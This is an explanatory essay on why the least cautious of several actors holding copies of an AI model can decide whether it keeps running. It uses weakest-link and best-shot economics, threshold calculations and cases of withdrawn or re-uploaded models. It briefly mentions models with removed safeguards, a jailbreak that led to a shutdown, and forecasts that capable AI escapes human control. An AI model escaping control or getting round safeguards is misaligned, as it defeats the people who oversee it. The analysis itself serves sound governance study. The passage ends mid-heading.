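# How the least cautious actor can decide whether a dangerous AI system keeps running

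## Why one actor can be enough to keep an AI system running

Shutting down an AI system means stopping every copy of it. Suppose five organisations each hold a complete copy of one model: the company that built it, two businesses that license it, a government laboratory and a university. New tests persuade most specialists that the model could cause a catastrophe. Four organisations switch their copies off, but the fifth, a licensee, looks at the same tests, judges the risk acceptable and keeps the system running. If the harm would spread beyond the licensee, the four organisations that stopped are still exposed to it, and so is everyone who never had a copy.

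The organisation least willing to stop has in effect decided for all five. Economists have studied problems like this since the 1980s as part of the theory of public goods. A public good benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they helped to provide it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate, the eradication of disease and a low risk of world war as examples. One country can benefit from a stable climate without leaving less of it for the others, and nobody can exclude a country from it. The absence of a dangerous AI system has both properties, so a person who did nothing to bring about the shutdown is as safe as the director who ordered it.

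The costs are much less evenly spread. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, treats robustness against AI failures as a public good whose benefits are diffuse but whose costs fall on whoever must slow development, narrow the use of a product or pay for standby capacity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, similarly notes that a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears a direct competitive cost, while society at large gets the benefit. In the example, each of the four organisations that stopped has given up revenue or research, but would have received only a small share of the protection that a complete shutdown would have given the whole world.

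An actor here is a company, state, host or person able to keep the system running without the others' help. A host is a business that runs other people's software on its computers. An engineer at the university who wants to keep the system running but has no access to the machines is not an actor. An aggregation rule, which economists also call a "social composition function", turns the actors' separate choices into one shared outcome.

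### The lowest dyke and the single interceptor

For a long time economists assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what people contributed. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, pointed out that many goods do not work this way. His main example was Anarchia, a low-lying island where each inhabitant can build a dyke along his or her own stretch of coast to guard against a rise in the sea. The sea comes in at the lowest point and floods the whole island, so the lowest stretch determines how well everyone is protected, however high the rest may be.

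This is the weakest-link rule, under which the shared outcome equals the smallest individual contribution. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a correction to the original article, gives the formula as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is what individual i contributes and X is the amount available to the community.

The rule affects behaviour as well as outcomes. In an invented example, four residents weigh the cost of building a dyke against the value of staying dry. Two would like a height of 3 metres, one would like 2 metres, and the last, who owns little that water could ruin, wants only 1 metre. If the last resident builds to 1 metre, the others gain nothing from going higher, because water will come in over the low stretch, so they build to 1 metre too. The average of the four preferred heights, 2.25 metres, has no effect on the result.

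Varian derives the same result in *System Reliability and Free Riding* for computer systems whose reliability depends on several people's efforts. Each person weighs the benefit of a working system against the cost of effort. Under the weakest-link rule, the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the reliability for everyone. When efforts add up instead, the person with the highest ratio sets it, and the others leave the work to that person.

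Hirshleifer drew a fairly hopeful conclusion. With ordinary public goods, people are tempted to free-ride, that is, to enjoy the result while others contribute. On Anarchia, nobody can profit by leaving the job to a neighbour, because the job then does not get done. The economist Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, reproduces a small numerical example from a later textbook by Jack and David Hirshleifer. Two people each receive a benefit of 2 if both contribute, and contributing costs 1. If both contribute, each comes out 1 ahead. If only one does, that person loses 1 and the other gets 0. Varian adds that when all the contributors are identical, the best level they can settle on voluntarily is also the best level for the group, however many of them there are.

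That hope is fragile because it depends on the residents wanting roughly the same thing. Suppose one of the two people owns a boat, so that a gap in the dyke is worth 1.5 to him as a harbour mouth (the new figure is invented). If he closes the gap, he comes out 1 ahead. If he leaves it open, he gets 1.5, but the island floods and his neighbour's wall is useless. He leaves it open because he does better with the gap than with the dyke, not because he is free-riding. An organisation that earns money from a dangerous AI system is in much the same position, which is the main reason the optimistic part of Hirshleifer's result does not carry over to shutdowns without further argument.

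Hirshleifer contrasted the weakest-link rule with the best-shot rule, under which the shared outcome equals the largest individual contribution, so one success is enough for everyone. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond uses asteroid defence as an example. If several countries fire interceptors at an approaching asteroid and one hits, every country is safe, including those that missed and those that never built one. The outcome for goods like this depends on the most capable or most motivated party, and the efforts of the others may be unnecessary.

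### A shutdown in symbols

A shutdown is simpler than a dyke in one respect, because each actor's choice comes down to yes or no. Write sᵢ = 1 if actor i stops and sᵢ = 0 if actor i continues. With n actors, the system is off only if

min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) = 1.

The minimum of a row of ones and zeros is 1 only when every entry is 1. In the opening example the choices are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. Their minimum is 0, so the system runs even though four of the five actors have stopped.

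The same fact can be written from the other side. Let rᵢ = 1 − sᵢ, so that rᵢ = 1 means that actor i keeps its copy running. The system as a whole is running if at least one r is 1, which is to say if

max(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ) = 1.

Keeping the system off therefore follows the weakest-link rule, and keeping it running follows the best-shot rule. The two statements are logically equivalent, as the table shows for five actors.

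| Choices (1 = stop, 0 = continue) | Smallest s | Largest r | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | off |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | running |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | running |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | running |

Both versions are useful because they draw attention to different facts. Someone who thinks of a shutdown as a dyke will look for the actor with the most to lose by stopping and ask what it would take to get that actor to stop too. Someone who thinks of continued operation as an interceptor will notice that one capable party is enough to keep the system running and ask how many such parties there are.

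The asteroid case differs in an important way, though. Hirshleifer's best-shot goods are things people want, and the usual worry is that nobody will supply them because everyone waits for somebody else. Most people, by assumption, want a dangerous AI system gone, but the party that supplies it has its own reasons, and the others are exposed to the danger whether they like it or not. Blomquist and colleagues apply the best-shot rule to a welcome case in AI, where a breakthrough in checking that a system is safe needs to happen only once for everyone to be able to use it. In a shutdown, the same rule works against safety because one party is enough to keep the dangerous system running.

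A shutdown also has to be maintained, like a dyke, for as long as the danger lasts. In the weakest-link formula, if an actor stops on Monday and restarts on Friday, its value goes from 1 back to 0, and the minimum falls to 0 as well.

### What makes an actor stop

So far we have taken each actor's choice as given. We can explain these choices by giving each actor a stopping threshold, the probability of catastrophe above which it switches the system off. An actor with a threshold of 1% stops on fairly slight evidence of danger, while one with a threshold of 30% keeps the system running until the chance of catastrophe seems to be nearly one in three.

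A threshold can reflect what the actor gains by continuing as well as how it feels about risk. Take an actor that values continued operation at G if all goes well and counts a catastrophe as a loss of L. At a probability of catastrophe p, it expects (1 − p)G − pL from continuing, and this falls to zero when p = G/(G + L). With invented values of G = 1 and L = 99, the threshold is 1%. If a second actor has the same gain but counts the loss as only 9, perhaps because it considers its own losses and ignores other people's, its threshold is 10%. (The sum assumes that stopping removes the danger. An actor that expects others to continue has a harder calculation to make.)

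Suppose the five organisations in the opening example have thresholds of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30% (again, illustrative figures), and all accept an estimate that the probability of catastrophe is 12%. The first four stop, but the fifth continues and will do so until the shared estimate rises above 30%. The average threshold, 9.6%, is well below the estimated risk, but it has no effect on whether the system runs. When everyone agrees on the probability p, the system is off only if p is greater than the largest threshold.

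Much well-meant effort can therefore be wasted. At an estimate of 12%, the system still runs if the four more careful organisations halve their thresholds, or if a sixth organisation with a threshold of 0.1% acquires a copy. Persuading the fifth organisation to lower its threshold from 30% to 15% does change something, because the system would then be shut down at any estimate above 15%, but it would still run at 12%. Once the fifth organisation's threshold is below 10%, the organisation with a threshold of 10% decides whether the system runs.

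Actors also disagree about p. An organisation with a threshold of 10% will continue if it puts p at 4%, and so will one with a threshold of 30% that puts p at 12%. "Least cautious actor" here therefore means the actor that would be the last to stop, whether because of its beliefs, its tolerance of risk or what it gains by continuing. The term is a little unfair to an actor that is merely optimistic, but that actor's decision to continue has the same effect on everyone else.

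*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem with the same structure, but caused by honest optimism. When any one of several well-meaning actors can act alone, harmful acts happen too often, because the actor with the most mistaken judgement decides. That actor is wrong about what is good for everyone, whereas the resident with the low dyke may fully understand the danger but find the wall too expensive.

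### Where one actor is not enough

The weakest-link rule applies to the dykes only if no resident can stay dry without relying on the others, and Brooks objects that on Anarchia a resident can. He imagines a square island divided between two people, each with a coastline two sides long. A resident who distrusts the neighbour's dyke can also build a wall along the boundary between them, completing a ring around their own land. The ring costs 50% more than the coastal dyke alone and keeps the resident dry whatever the neighbour does.

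For AI, the counterpart would be a defence that works even while somebody else's copy is running. A bank might harden its own network against attacks by such a copy, but it is hard to imagine a private defence against a pandemic that the copy helped to start. Blomquist and colleagues compare unsafe AI development to infectious disease, which arises in one place and crosses borders, and say that unsafe development anywhere could create risks for all. How far that is true depends on the danger. Where a private defence is available, the least cautious actor decides only for itself and for those who cannot afford that defence.

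*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes a model on known infrastructure, for which an off switch can work, from activity that crosses several organisations, for which it is less dependable. If one company alone holds a model and runs it on its own computers, the number of actors, n, is 1, so the minimum is that company's own value and the company decides whether the model keeps running. Its managers may disagree about the decision, and a court or a government may force it on them, but a reckless competitor cannot keep the model running as long as nobody else obtains a copy.

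## Finding out who can keep the system running and which rule applies

It is easier to work out who controls a model by listing what it needs to run and then finding out who has those things. The name on the product is not enough, because other organisations may hold copies of the model, and the company that sells it may depend on a landlord, a lender or a regulator.

An AI system needs its weights (the numerical parameters a model acquires in training), chips to run them on, electricity, money and legal permission. An analyst can list everyone who holds each of these, including people who have a copy of the weights and do nothing with it. Anyone on the list is an actor if the system would still run if everyone else stopped.

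"Everyone else" cannot include every supplier, because if every power station stopped too, no system would run and there would be no actors at all. An electricity company that sells to anyone will presumably go on selling, so we can take its supply as given. We cannot do the same for a supplier that might refuse and that the customer cannot replace. Suppose a developer holds the weights but can run them only on one cloud company's machines. Neither can keep the system running alone, but together they can, so they count as one actor, which stops as soon as the more cautious of the two does.

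Some invented numbers show how this works. The developer has a stopping threshold of 20% and the cloud company one of 5%, so the pair stops at 5%. If a second cloud company with a threshold of 15% offers its machines, the developer can move there, and the system runs until the estimated risk passes 15%. A third cloud company with a threshold of 40% raises the figure only to 20%, because at that point the developer itself stops. In general, let tᵢ be the threshold of holder i, and let each group g be a set of holders who between them have just what the system needs. If everyone accepts the same estimate of the risk, the system runs up to

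T = max over all groups g of (min of tᵢ within g).

Within a group the most cautious member decides, and among the groups the least cautious one does.

Actors under the same owner, host or government should usually count as one. If twenty start-ups rent machines from a cloud company that would cut them all off together, counting them as twenty makes a shutdown look much harder than it is. They should still be counted separately if the host cannot tell what its tenants are running, or if the government could order a stop but would not. The count may also need updating when ownership changes. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, mentions Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a website from which many people download models. Nvidia also makes chips, so an inventory that listed the chip maker and the website separately now needs to show one owner for both.

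We also have to decide what counts as the same system. A rival may have built a different model that can do the same dangerous things, and that model will keep running after every copy of the first has stopped. The rival belongs on the list if the danger is something both models can do, such as help design a pathogen, and so does everyone else with a model that capable, but not if the danger comes from a fault found only in the first model. We should therefore keep one list for the model and another for the danger. Altered copies go on both if they are still at least as dangerous as the original. In July 2026, according to Stokel-Walker, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that someone has removed the safeguards.

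### Closed models

The list of actors who can keep a system running is shortest when the model is closed and runs on its maker's own servers. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on two new models from the American company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Reed (2026) reports in *Anthropic Pulls Claude Fable and Mythos AI Models After Feds Claim Jailbreak* that the company said it had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, and could only do so by shutting both models down entirely. It shut them down over a weekend, though it disagreed that the evidence justified doing so. Anthropic needed legal permission to offer the models, so the company and the government formed one actor, and the more cautious of the two decided. However, ending a service does not destroy the weights, and a company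 that still has them can restart the model when the order lapses.

The list of actors is harder to draw up when several cloud companies host a closed model. Suppose a developer runs its model on its own machines and lets three cloud companies sell access to it. If the weights on the clouds work only with a digital key that the developer can withdraw, the developer can stop all four operations and is the only actor. If each cloud company holds weights that it can run unaided, there are four potential actors, and only a contract obliges the cloud companies to stop when the developer tells them to. They would probably honour it, but enforcing it in court would take months, and a cloud company's own government might order it to keep the model running. Someone judging whether a shutdown would work should therefore ask to see the technical means of cutting the clouds off, and should count each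 cloud company as an actor if there is none.

### Open weights and withdrawn models

Open weights are the published numerical parameters of a model, which anyone with enough computing power can copy and run. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how quickly publication changes who can keep a system running. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company began offering the model on 23 October 2026, only through its own services, and promised to release the full weights by 4 November. For about twelve days, Moonshot could have stopped the model by itself. It took at least one precaution while it had sole control. Before releasing the weights, it removed hacking material from the model's data, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. By 5 November, anyone could download the weights.

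Someone who can download the weights may still lack the hardware to run them. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time. At half a byte per parameter, a common compressed format, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, which requires at least eight data-centre chips with 192 gigabytes each. A household computer cannot hold that much, but a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group could buy or rent the chips. If one chip maker refused to supply them, that would not be enough to prevent this, since Huawei has announced support for the model on its own chips.

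Public listings give a rough count of the commercial hosts for Kimi K3, the July 2026 model on which Moonshot built K3.1 Pro. The programmer Simon Willison noted at its release that seven providers were already offering it through a single marketplace, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* later listed eleven. Moonshot has some legal control over who hosts the model. The K3 licence requires a company that sells the model as a service to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, but only if the company's revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months (Willison, 2026). The number of actors who can keep the model running could be lower than eleven, because several providers may rent from the same cloud company, or far higher, because private copies appear in no catalogue.

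Several makers of open models have changed their minds after publication. In 2024 Microsoft researchers published the language model WizardLM-2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded it, and the copies spread, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* recounts. *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B* is by OctoAI, a commercial host that had launched the model just as Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI kept it available under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so searching hosts' catalogues for "WizardLM" could have missed it.

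In two newer cases, users also put copies of Microsoft's models online. In September 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that it had removed the code for VibeVoice, a text-to-speech model, after discovering that people were using it in unintended ways. Users had put a backup online the day before the announcement, and others re-uploaded the weights. ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026) records that the company's Asian arm released Mage-Flow, a small image model, under the MIT licence in July 2026. The model has since disappeared from Microsoft's Hugging Face page, for reasons that are not public, but a user who had kept a copy re-uploaded it. The description of that copy, also titled *Mage-Flow*, points out that the MIT licence permits redistribution, so Microsoft had given users legal permission to share the weights when it released them.

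The model was not a danger to the world in any of these cases, and nobody seems to have tried very hard to track down the copies. These cases show that a maker can achieve very little alone after publication, but they don't show what a determined government could do.

Outsiders pushed harder in 2025, when payment companies pressed Civitai, a site for sharing image models, to ban models that imitate real people, and cut off the site's money. Users had made nonconsensual pornography with some of these models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how Civitai's users organised an archive and moved more than 5,000 of the models to another host, Hugging Face.

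### What happened when suppliers dropped a website

The best measurements of suppliers withdrawing one after another come from outside AI. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, studied Kiwi Farms, an internet forum whose members organise harassment. In August 2022 a Canadian activist targeted by the forum's members began a campaign to make technology companies drop the site. The researchers collected all 10.1 million public posts on the forum and estimates of its web traffic from July to December 2022, which let them track the effect of each withdrawal.

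Cloudflare, which protected the forum against attacks meant to overload it, ended its service on 3 September. Activity fell by about 20%, but the publicity brought the forum about 50% more visits and 85% more visitors. Many of these visitors went to a Russian address protected by a competitor, DDoS-Guard. DDoS-Guard dropped the forum on 5 September, and a third protection company, DiamWall, dropped it on 15 September. The forum was completely offline from 19 to 26 September, and its owner restored it on the 27th. On 23 October it was blocked by Zayo, one of the roughly fifteen largest networks that carry the internet's traffic, and it had no activity for another week before it came back for good. By the end of the study, the forum ran on a hosting company that its owner had founded.

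Posts, active users and traffic settled at about half their earlier level. Roughly 87% of casual users left, but half of the core members stayed. Vu and colleagues conclude that court orders against one service provider at a time are unlikely to work very well unless the authorities can also stop the people who maintain the site.

The test for an actor leads to the same conclusion. Cloudflare provided something the forum needed, but the owner could replace it, and he had the data, the software and the will to carry on. He had time to move because the companies left one by one, but activity on the forum fell to zero in the weeks when no company would carry it. An AI model's operator may find it harder to move, because few places have enough chips. But a forum has to be open to the public, while a model can run in private, where a refusal by the large networks would make less difference.

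The aggregation rule determines whether partial success does any good. Shrinking a harassment forum by half spares some of its victims, but shutting down half the running copies of an AI system may not help at all if one copy is enough for a catastrophe.

### Rules between the extremes

Varian considers a third rule besides weakest-link and best-shot, called "total effort", under which contributions add up. For example, the strength of a city wall may depend on the combined work of all its builders. A shutdown follows this rule when the harm grows with the number of copies in use. If ten equally busy hosts run a model that swindlers use to write letters, and nine stop, nine tenths of the fraud may stop too.

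Varian shows that when actors differ in how burdensome they find effort, adding more of them makes a system more reliable under the total-effort rule but less reliable under the weakest-link rule. A larger group is more likely to include both someone who finds effort unusually easy, which helps under total effort, and someone who finds it unusually hard, which does harm under weakest link.

Many situations lie somewhere between these rules. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, use a formula that covers the whole range:

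G = (β₁g₁^ρ + β₂g₂^ρ + … + βₙgₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here gᵢ is actor i's contribution, βᵢ is a weight, and G is the shared outcome. ρ (rho) measures how well one actor's contribution can stand in for another's. At ρ = 1, contributions add up. Below 1, smaller contributions count for more, which gives a "weaker-link" rule, and G approaches the smallest contribution as ρ falls towards minus infinity. Above 1, larger contributions count for more, which gives a "better-shot" rule, and G approaches the largest contribution as ρ rises towards infinity.

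As an illustration, suppose two actors contribute 1 and 4 units of care, each with a weight of one half. At ρ = 1 the outcome is their average, 2.5. At ρ = −1 it is 1.6, and at ρ = −10 it is 1.07, hardly more than the smaller contribution. If the careless actor adds a unit of care when ρ is −1, the outcome rises from 1.6 to 2.67. The same addition by the careful actor raises it only to 1.67, a sixteenth of the gain, though under the strict weakest-link rule it would achieve nothing. Something similar may hold when hosts screen their customers for criminals, because some of those a careful host turns away will give up before they reach a careless one.

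Cornes and Hartley also found a reason for caution about the weakest-link rule, because actors may not reach its best stable outcome. Under the strict rule, any common level of effort from zero up to the level that the least keen actor prefers can be stable. Their weaker-link rules each have only one stable outcome. When they moved those rules ever closer to the strict one, this outcome typically did not approach the best of the strict rule's stable outcomes.

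Sometimes a system needs more than one participant but not all of them. A model might be so large that no single host has enough chips, though any three of five hosts do if they pool them. The system then runs as long as at least k = 3 of n = 5 continue. Using the illustrative thresholds from the opening example, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%, we can see how much this changes:

| Hosts needed to run the system (k) | Estimated risk above which it goes off |
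|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 4 | 2% |
| 5 | 1% |

The system's threshold is the kth highest on the list. At k = 1 the least cautious actor decides, and at k = 5 the most cautious one does. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, which fits on eight large chips, k is clearly 1.

### Five systems and five answers

So far each case has concerned one system that either runs or does not. When rivals run separate systems, the question is how their risks combine. Suppose that five actors each have a system of their own and that, over some period, the probabilities of these systems causing a catastrophe are 1%, 1%, 2%, 2% and 10%. (All five figures are invented.)

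If the systems fail independently and any one failure is a catastrophe for everyone, the world comes through only if all five behave. The probabilities of that multiply, so the combined risk is

1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.90) = 0.153, or 15.3%.

The failures may not be independent. If anything that made a careful system fail would also make the worst one fail, the careful systems add no danger and the total risk is 10%, the largest single risk on the list. If no two systems could fail in the same period, the risks would add up to 16%. With no defence against a failure, the total risk must lie between 10% and 16%, however the failures are connected.

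The average, 3.2%, would be the risk if only one of the five systems ran, chosen at random. If the most careful actor's system could protect everyone against the others, the risk would be 1%, the chance that this system fails.

What is worth doing also depends on which rule applies. The table compares persuading the worst actor to cut its risk from 10% to 2% with helping one of the two most careful actors to cut its risk from 1% to 0.5%.

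| How the risks combine | At the start | Worst actor cut to 2% | One careful actor cut to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weaknesses: the largest risk | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Independent failures | 15.3% | 7.8% | 14.9% |
| Average | 3.2% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| The most careful system protects everyone | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |

If failures are independent, reforming the worst actor roughly halves the combined risk, from 15.3% to 7.8%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the four actors that nobody was worried about. Adding actors increases the combined risk even when they are careful. Without that reform, a sixth system with a 1% risk would raise the combined risk from 15.3% to 16.1% without changing the largest single risk.

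### Exposure to the worst system or defence by the best

People disagree about which row of that table describes advanced AI. The forecasts in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) imply that everyone is exposed to the worst system. Barnett and Scher write from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI work. They expect that, on the present course, developers will openly release highly capable models, which would help malicious people to make biological weapons, for example. They are pessimistic about "defensive acceleration", a proposal to invest heavily in technologies that protect against attack, because some weapons, especially biological ones, look much easier to make than to defend against. They also expect very capable systems to escape human control by default, in which case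 it would hardly matter who had built them.

The case for defence starts from the fact that careful actors have AI too, often better AI. A company with the strongest model can search widely used software for flaws and repair them before anyone with a weaker model finds them. One laboratory's vaccine can protect people in every country. If the best systems stay far enough ahead, a careless actor's system may cause local trouble but no catastrophe, and shutting down the best systems would remove that protection.

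Varian's paper includes a small model of attack and defence in which the outcome depends on each side's ratio of cost to benefit. Each unit of effort costs the defender c and the attacker d. The defender values a working system at v, and the attacker gains w if the system fails. Whether the system works depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If c/v is smaller than d/w, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If c/v is larger, the defender has to make as much effort as it can, and the attacker keeps attacking.

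Suppose safety is worth 100 to the defender, success is worth 10 to the attacker, and each unit of effort costs either of them 1 (invented figures again). The ratios of cost to value are 0.01 for the defender and 0.1 for the attacker, so the attacker gives up. If the attack is a pathogen and each unit of defence costs 20, the defender's ratio rises to 0.2, and the attacker keeps going even though the defender has ten times as much at stake. Barnett and Scher in effect believe that biological weapons have costs of this second kind. The model assumes an attacker that weighs costs against gains, so it is of little use for accidents, where nobody makes that calculation.

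Some of the disagreement comes from people having different harms in mind. Blomquist and colleagues, who examine AI safety as a global public good, assign different rules to different parts of it. They say standards for assessing systems need combined effort from many parties, much as controlling ozone-destroying chemicals needed both the countries that produced them and those that used them. Basic monitoring is a weakest-link problem, and a breakthrough in verification is a best-shot one. They also warn that framing safety as a public good, and so as everybody's responsibility, may make it easier for the few developers and states that create most of the risk to avoid theirs. That is a good reason to list the actors before discussing public goods.

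Blomquist and colleagues also describe a "safety-capability paradox" that weakens the case for defence. Safety measures often need advanced AI or help to advance it, so an actor that shares its best defences may make careless actors more capable. If it withholds them, they do not protect everyone. Even a free, harmless defence has to reach its users. One company may find a flaw in hospital software and write the repair, which is a best-shot success, but each hospital has to install it, and the slowest ones stay open to attack.

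To find out which side is right about a particular harm, we would need to see how the damage changes when the best defence improves and the worst system stays the same. When someone publishes a poorly guarded open-weight model, researchers could test this by comparing losses from attacks that use the model in organisations with and without the best available defences. If both groups suffer similarly heavy losses, defence is not working and everyone is exposed to the worst system. If only the undefended organisations suffer, defence works for those who have it, and the weak link is getting it to the rest. If losses stay low in both groups, the best actors may be protecting everyone, provided that attackers were trying.

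Nobody can run this comparison on a catastrophe that would happen only once. The nearest substitute is an exercise in which one team attacks with the worst-guarded model and another defends with the best. Such an exercise is fairly realistic for computer networks but much less so for pandemics. Until there is better evidence, it seems prudent to assume that the worst system determines the risk from pathogens and loss of control, and to leave the question open for cyberattacks.

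A wrong assumption about which rule applies can waste effort or increase the risk. Suppose the five systems fail independently, but a funder believes that the best one protects everyone. It pays for improvements at one of the most careful companies, and the risk falls from 15.3% to 14.9%, when the same effort spent on the worst actor might have brought it to 7.8%. Now suppose the best system does protect everyone, but campaigners believe that the worst one endangers everyone. Reforming the worst actor doesn't reduce the risk. If they also persuade the two most careful actors to shut down, the risk doubles to 2%, because everyone then depends on the best remaining system.

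The law can go wrong in the same way. Varian shows that under total effort, it works well to make the party that can prevent failure most cheaply pay for all the damage, whether or not it was careless. The other parties, sure of full compensation, do nothing, which is harmless because the liable party should be doing all the work anyway. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone's effort is necessary, but a party that expects full compensation has no reason to make any. So the court has to set a standard of care and make whoever falls below it pay for the damage.

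## Calculating what the number of actors and their differences in caution do

An analyst who knows every actor's stopping threshold needs no formula, because the system is shut down when the estimated risk passes the highest threshold. Usually, though, an inventory shows only how many actors there are and roughly how cautious such organisations are. That is enough to estimate the highest threshold, which depends predictably on the number of actors and how much their thresholds differ.

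To keep the calculation simple, suppose that each actor's threshold is fixed, that no actor reacts to what the others do, and that they all accept the same estimate of the risk and make no honest errors of judgement.

### The expected highest threshold

We can treat each actor's threshold as an independent random draw from a large population of possible actors. We assume that thresholds in this population follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with average μ (mu) and standard deviation σ (sigma). The standard deviation, or spread, measures how far thresholds typically lie from the average. In a normal distribution, about two thirds of values lie within one standard deviation of the average.

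The chance that a single actor's threshold lies below an estimated risk p is Φ((p − μ)/σ), where Φ (phi) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The system goes off only if all N thresholds lie below p, so we multiply this chance by itself N times:

P(off) = Φ((p − μ)/σ)^N.

This example uses a mean threshold of 10% and a spread of 4 percentage points. These figures are invented, as are those in the other examples below. The table gives the chance that every actor stops.

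| Estimated risk | 1 actor | 5 actors | 20 actors | 100 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 15% | 89% | 57% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 99% | 97% | 88% | 54% |

At an estimated risk of 15%, almost any single actor would stop, but a group of twenty probably includes one that would not.

It is often handier to have one number for the whole group, and the natural choice is the average value of the highest threshold:

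expected highest threshold = μ + σ × e(N).

Here e(N) is the average value of the highest of N draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For two actors we can find it almost by hand. The higher of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them, and two such draws lie 1.128 apart on average, so e(2) is 0.564. For larger groups we need an integral:

e(N) = N ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(N−1) dz,

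taken over all values of z, where φ(z) is the height of the curve at z. The factor N is there because any of the actors may turn out to have the highest threshold. The factor φ(z) covers the chance that this actor's threshold is z, and Φ(z)^(N−1) is the chance that all the others are lower.

*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) includes a few lines of Python that compute the integral for the expected gap between the highest and lowest draws, which is twice e(N) because the bell curve is symmetrical. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists e(N) for every N up to 200. The next table uses those values, again with a mean threshold of 10%.

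| Actors (N) | e(N) | Spread 0 | Spread 4 points | Spread 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 10% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 10% | 14.7% | 19.3% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10% | 16.2% | 22.3% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 10% | 17.5% | 24.9% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10% | 20.0% | 30.1% |

With a spread of 4 points, going from five actors to twenty raises the expected highest threshold from 14.7% to 17.5%. Keeping five actors but doubling the spread to 8 points raises it to 19.3%, which would take about sixty actors at the original spread. With no spread, the number of actors does not matter, because if every organisation would stop at 10%, the highest threshold is 10% whether there is one organisation or a hundred.

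Each doubling of the number of actors also adds a little less than the one before. With a spread of 4 points, going from one actor to two adds 2.3 points, from ten to twenty adds 1.3, and from 100 to 200 adds just under 1.

These are averages, and any particular group may be well above or below them. In 80% of groups of five actors, the highest threshold falls between 11.3% and 18.1%. An estimated risk of 14.7% would make all five stop only about half the time. For a 90% chance that all five would stop, the estimate must reach 18.1%.

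### Actors with something in common

So far the draws have been independent, but AI companies hire from the same universities and read the same safety research, so their thresholds probably rise and fall together to some extent. Let r be the correlation between any two actors' thresholds, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. We can then split each threshold into a shared part and an individual part:

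tᵢ = μ + σ(√r × C + √(1 − r) × Zᵢ).

C is the same for everyone and Zᵢ belongs to actor i alone. Both follow the standard bell curve. C moves all the thresholds up or down together, so it has no effect on which actor is the least cautious, and on average it is zero. Only the individual parts separate the actors, and they have a smaller spread than before:

expected highest threshold = μ + σ × √(1 − r) × e(N).

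*Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) gives a general method for deriving the averages of ranked values in a correlated group from those in an uncorrelated one. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected highest threshold among twenty actors falls from 17.5% to 15.3%. With a correlation of 0.75, it falls to 13.7%, exactly half as far above the average threshold as it would be without correlation.

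This is only partly reassuring, because actors that resemble one another may all be incautious. At a correlation of 0.75, the part of the variation in thresholds that the actors share has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. If the whole industry is one such standard deviation bolder than the analyst assumed, the expected highest threshold among the twenty actors is 17.2%, almost as high as it would be with no correlation.

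The σ in the formula describes the whole population of possible actors. If an analyst instead measures how much the actual actors' thresholds differ from one another, that measurement already excludes the part they share. Multiplying by √(1 − r) would then correct for the shared part a second time and make the group look safer than it is.

Actors' thresholds can also be negatively correlated. If worried researchers leave one company for its only rival, the first company may become bolder as the second becomes more careful. With two actors and a correlation of −0.5, the expected highest threshold is 12.8%, compared with 12.3% when there is no correlation. The effect is limited in larger groups because the thresholds cannot all be strongly negatively correlated with one another. With five actors, the correlation shared by every pair cannot go below −0.25, which would raise the expected highest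 threshold from 14.7% to 15.2%.

### Actors with very high thresholds

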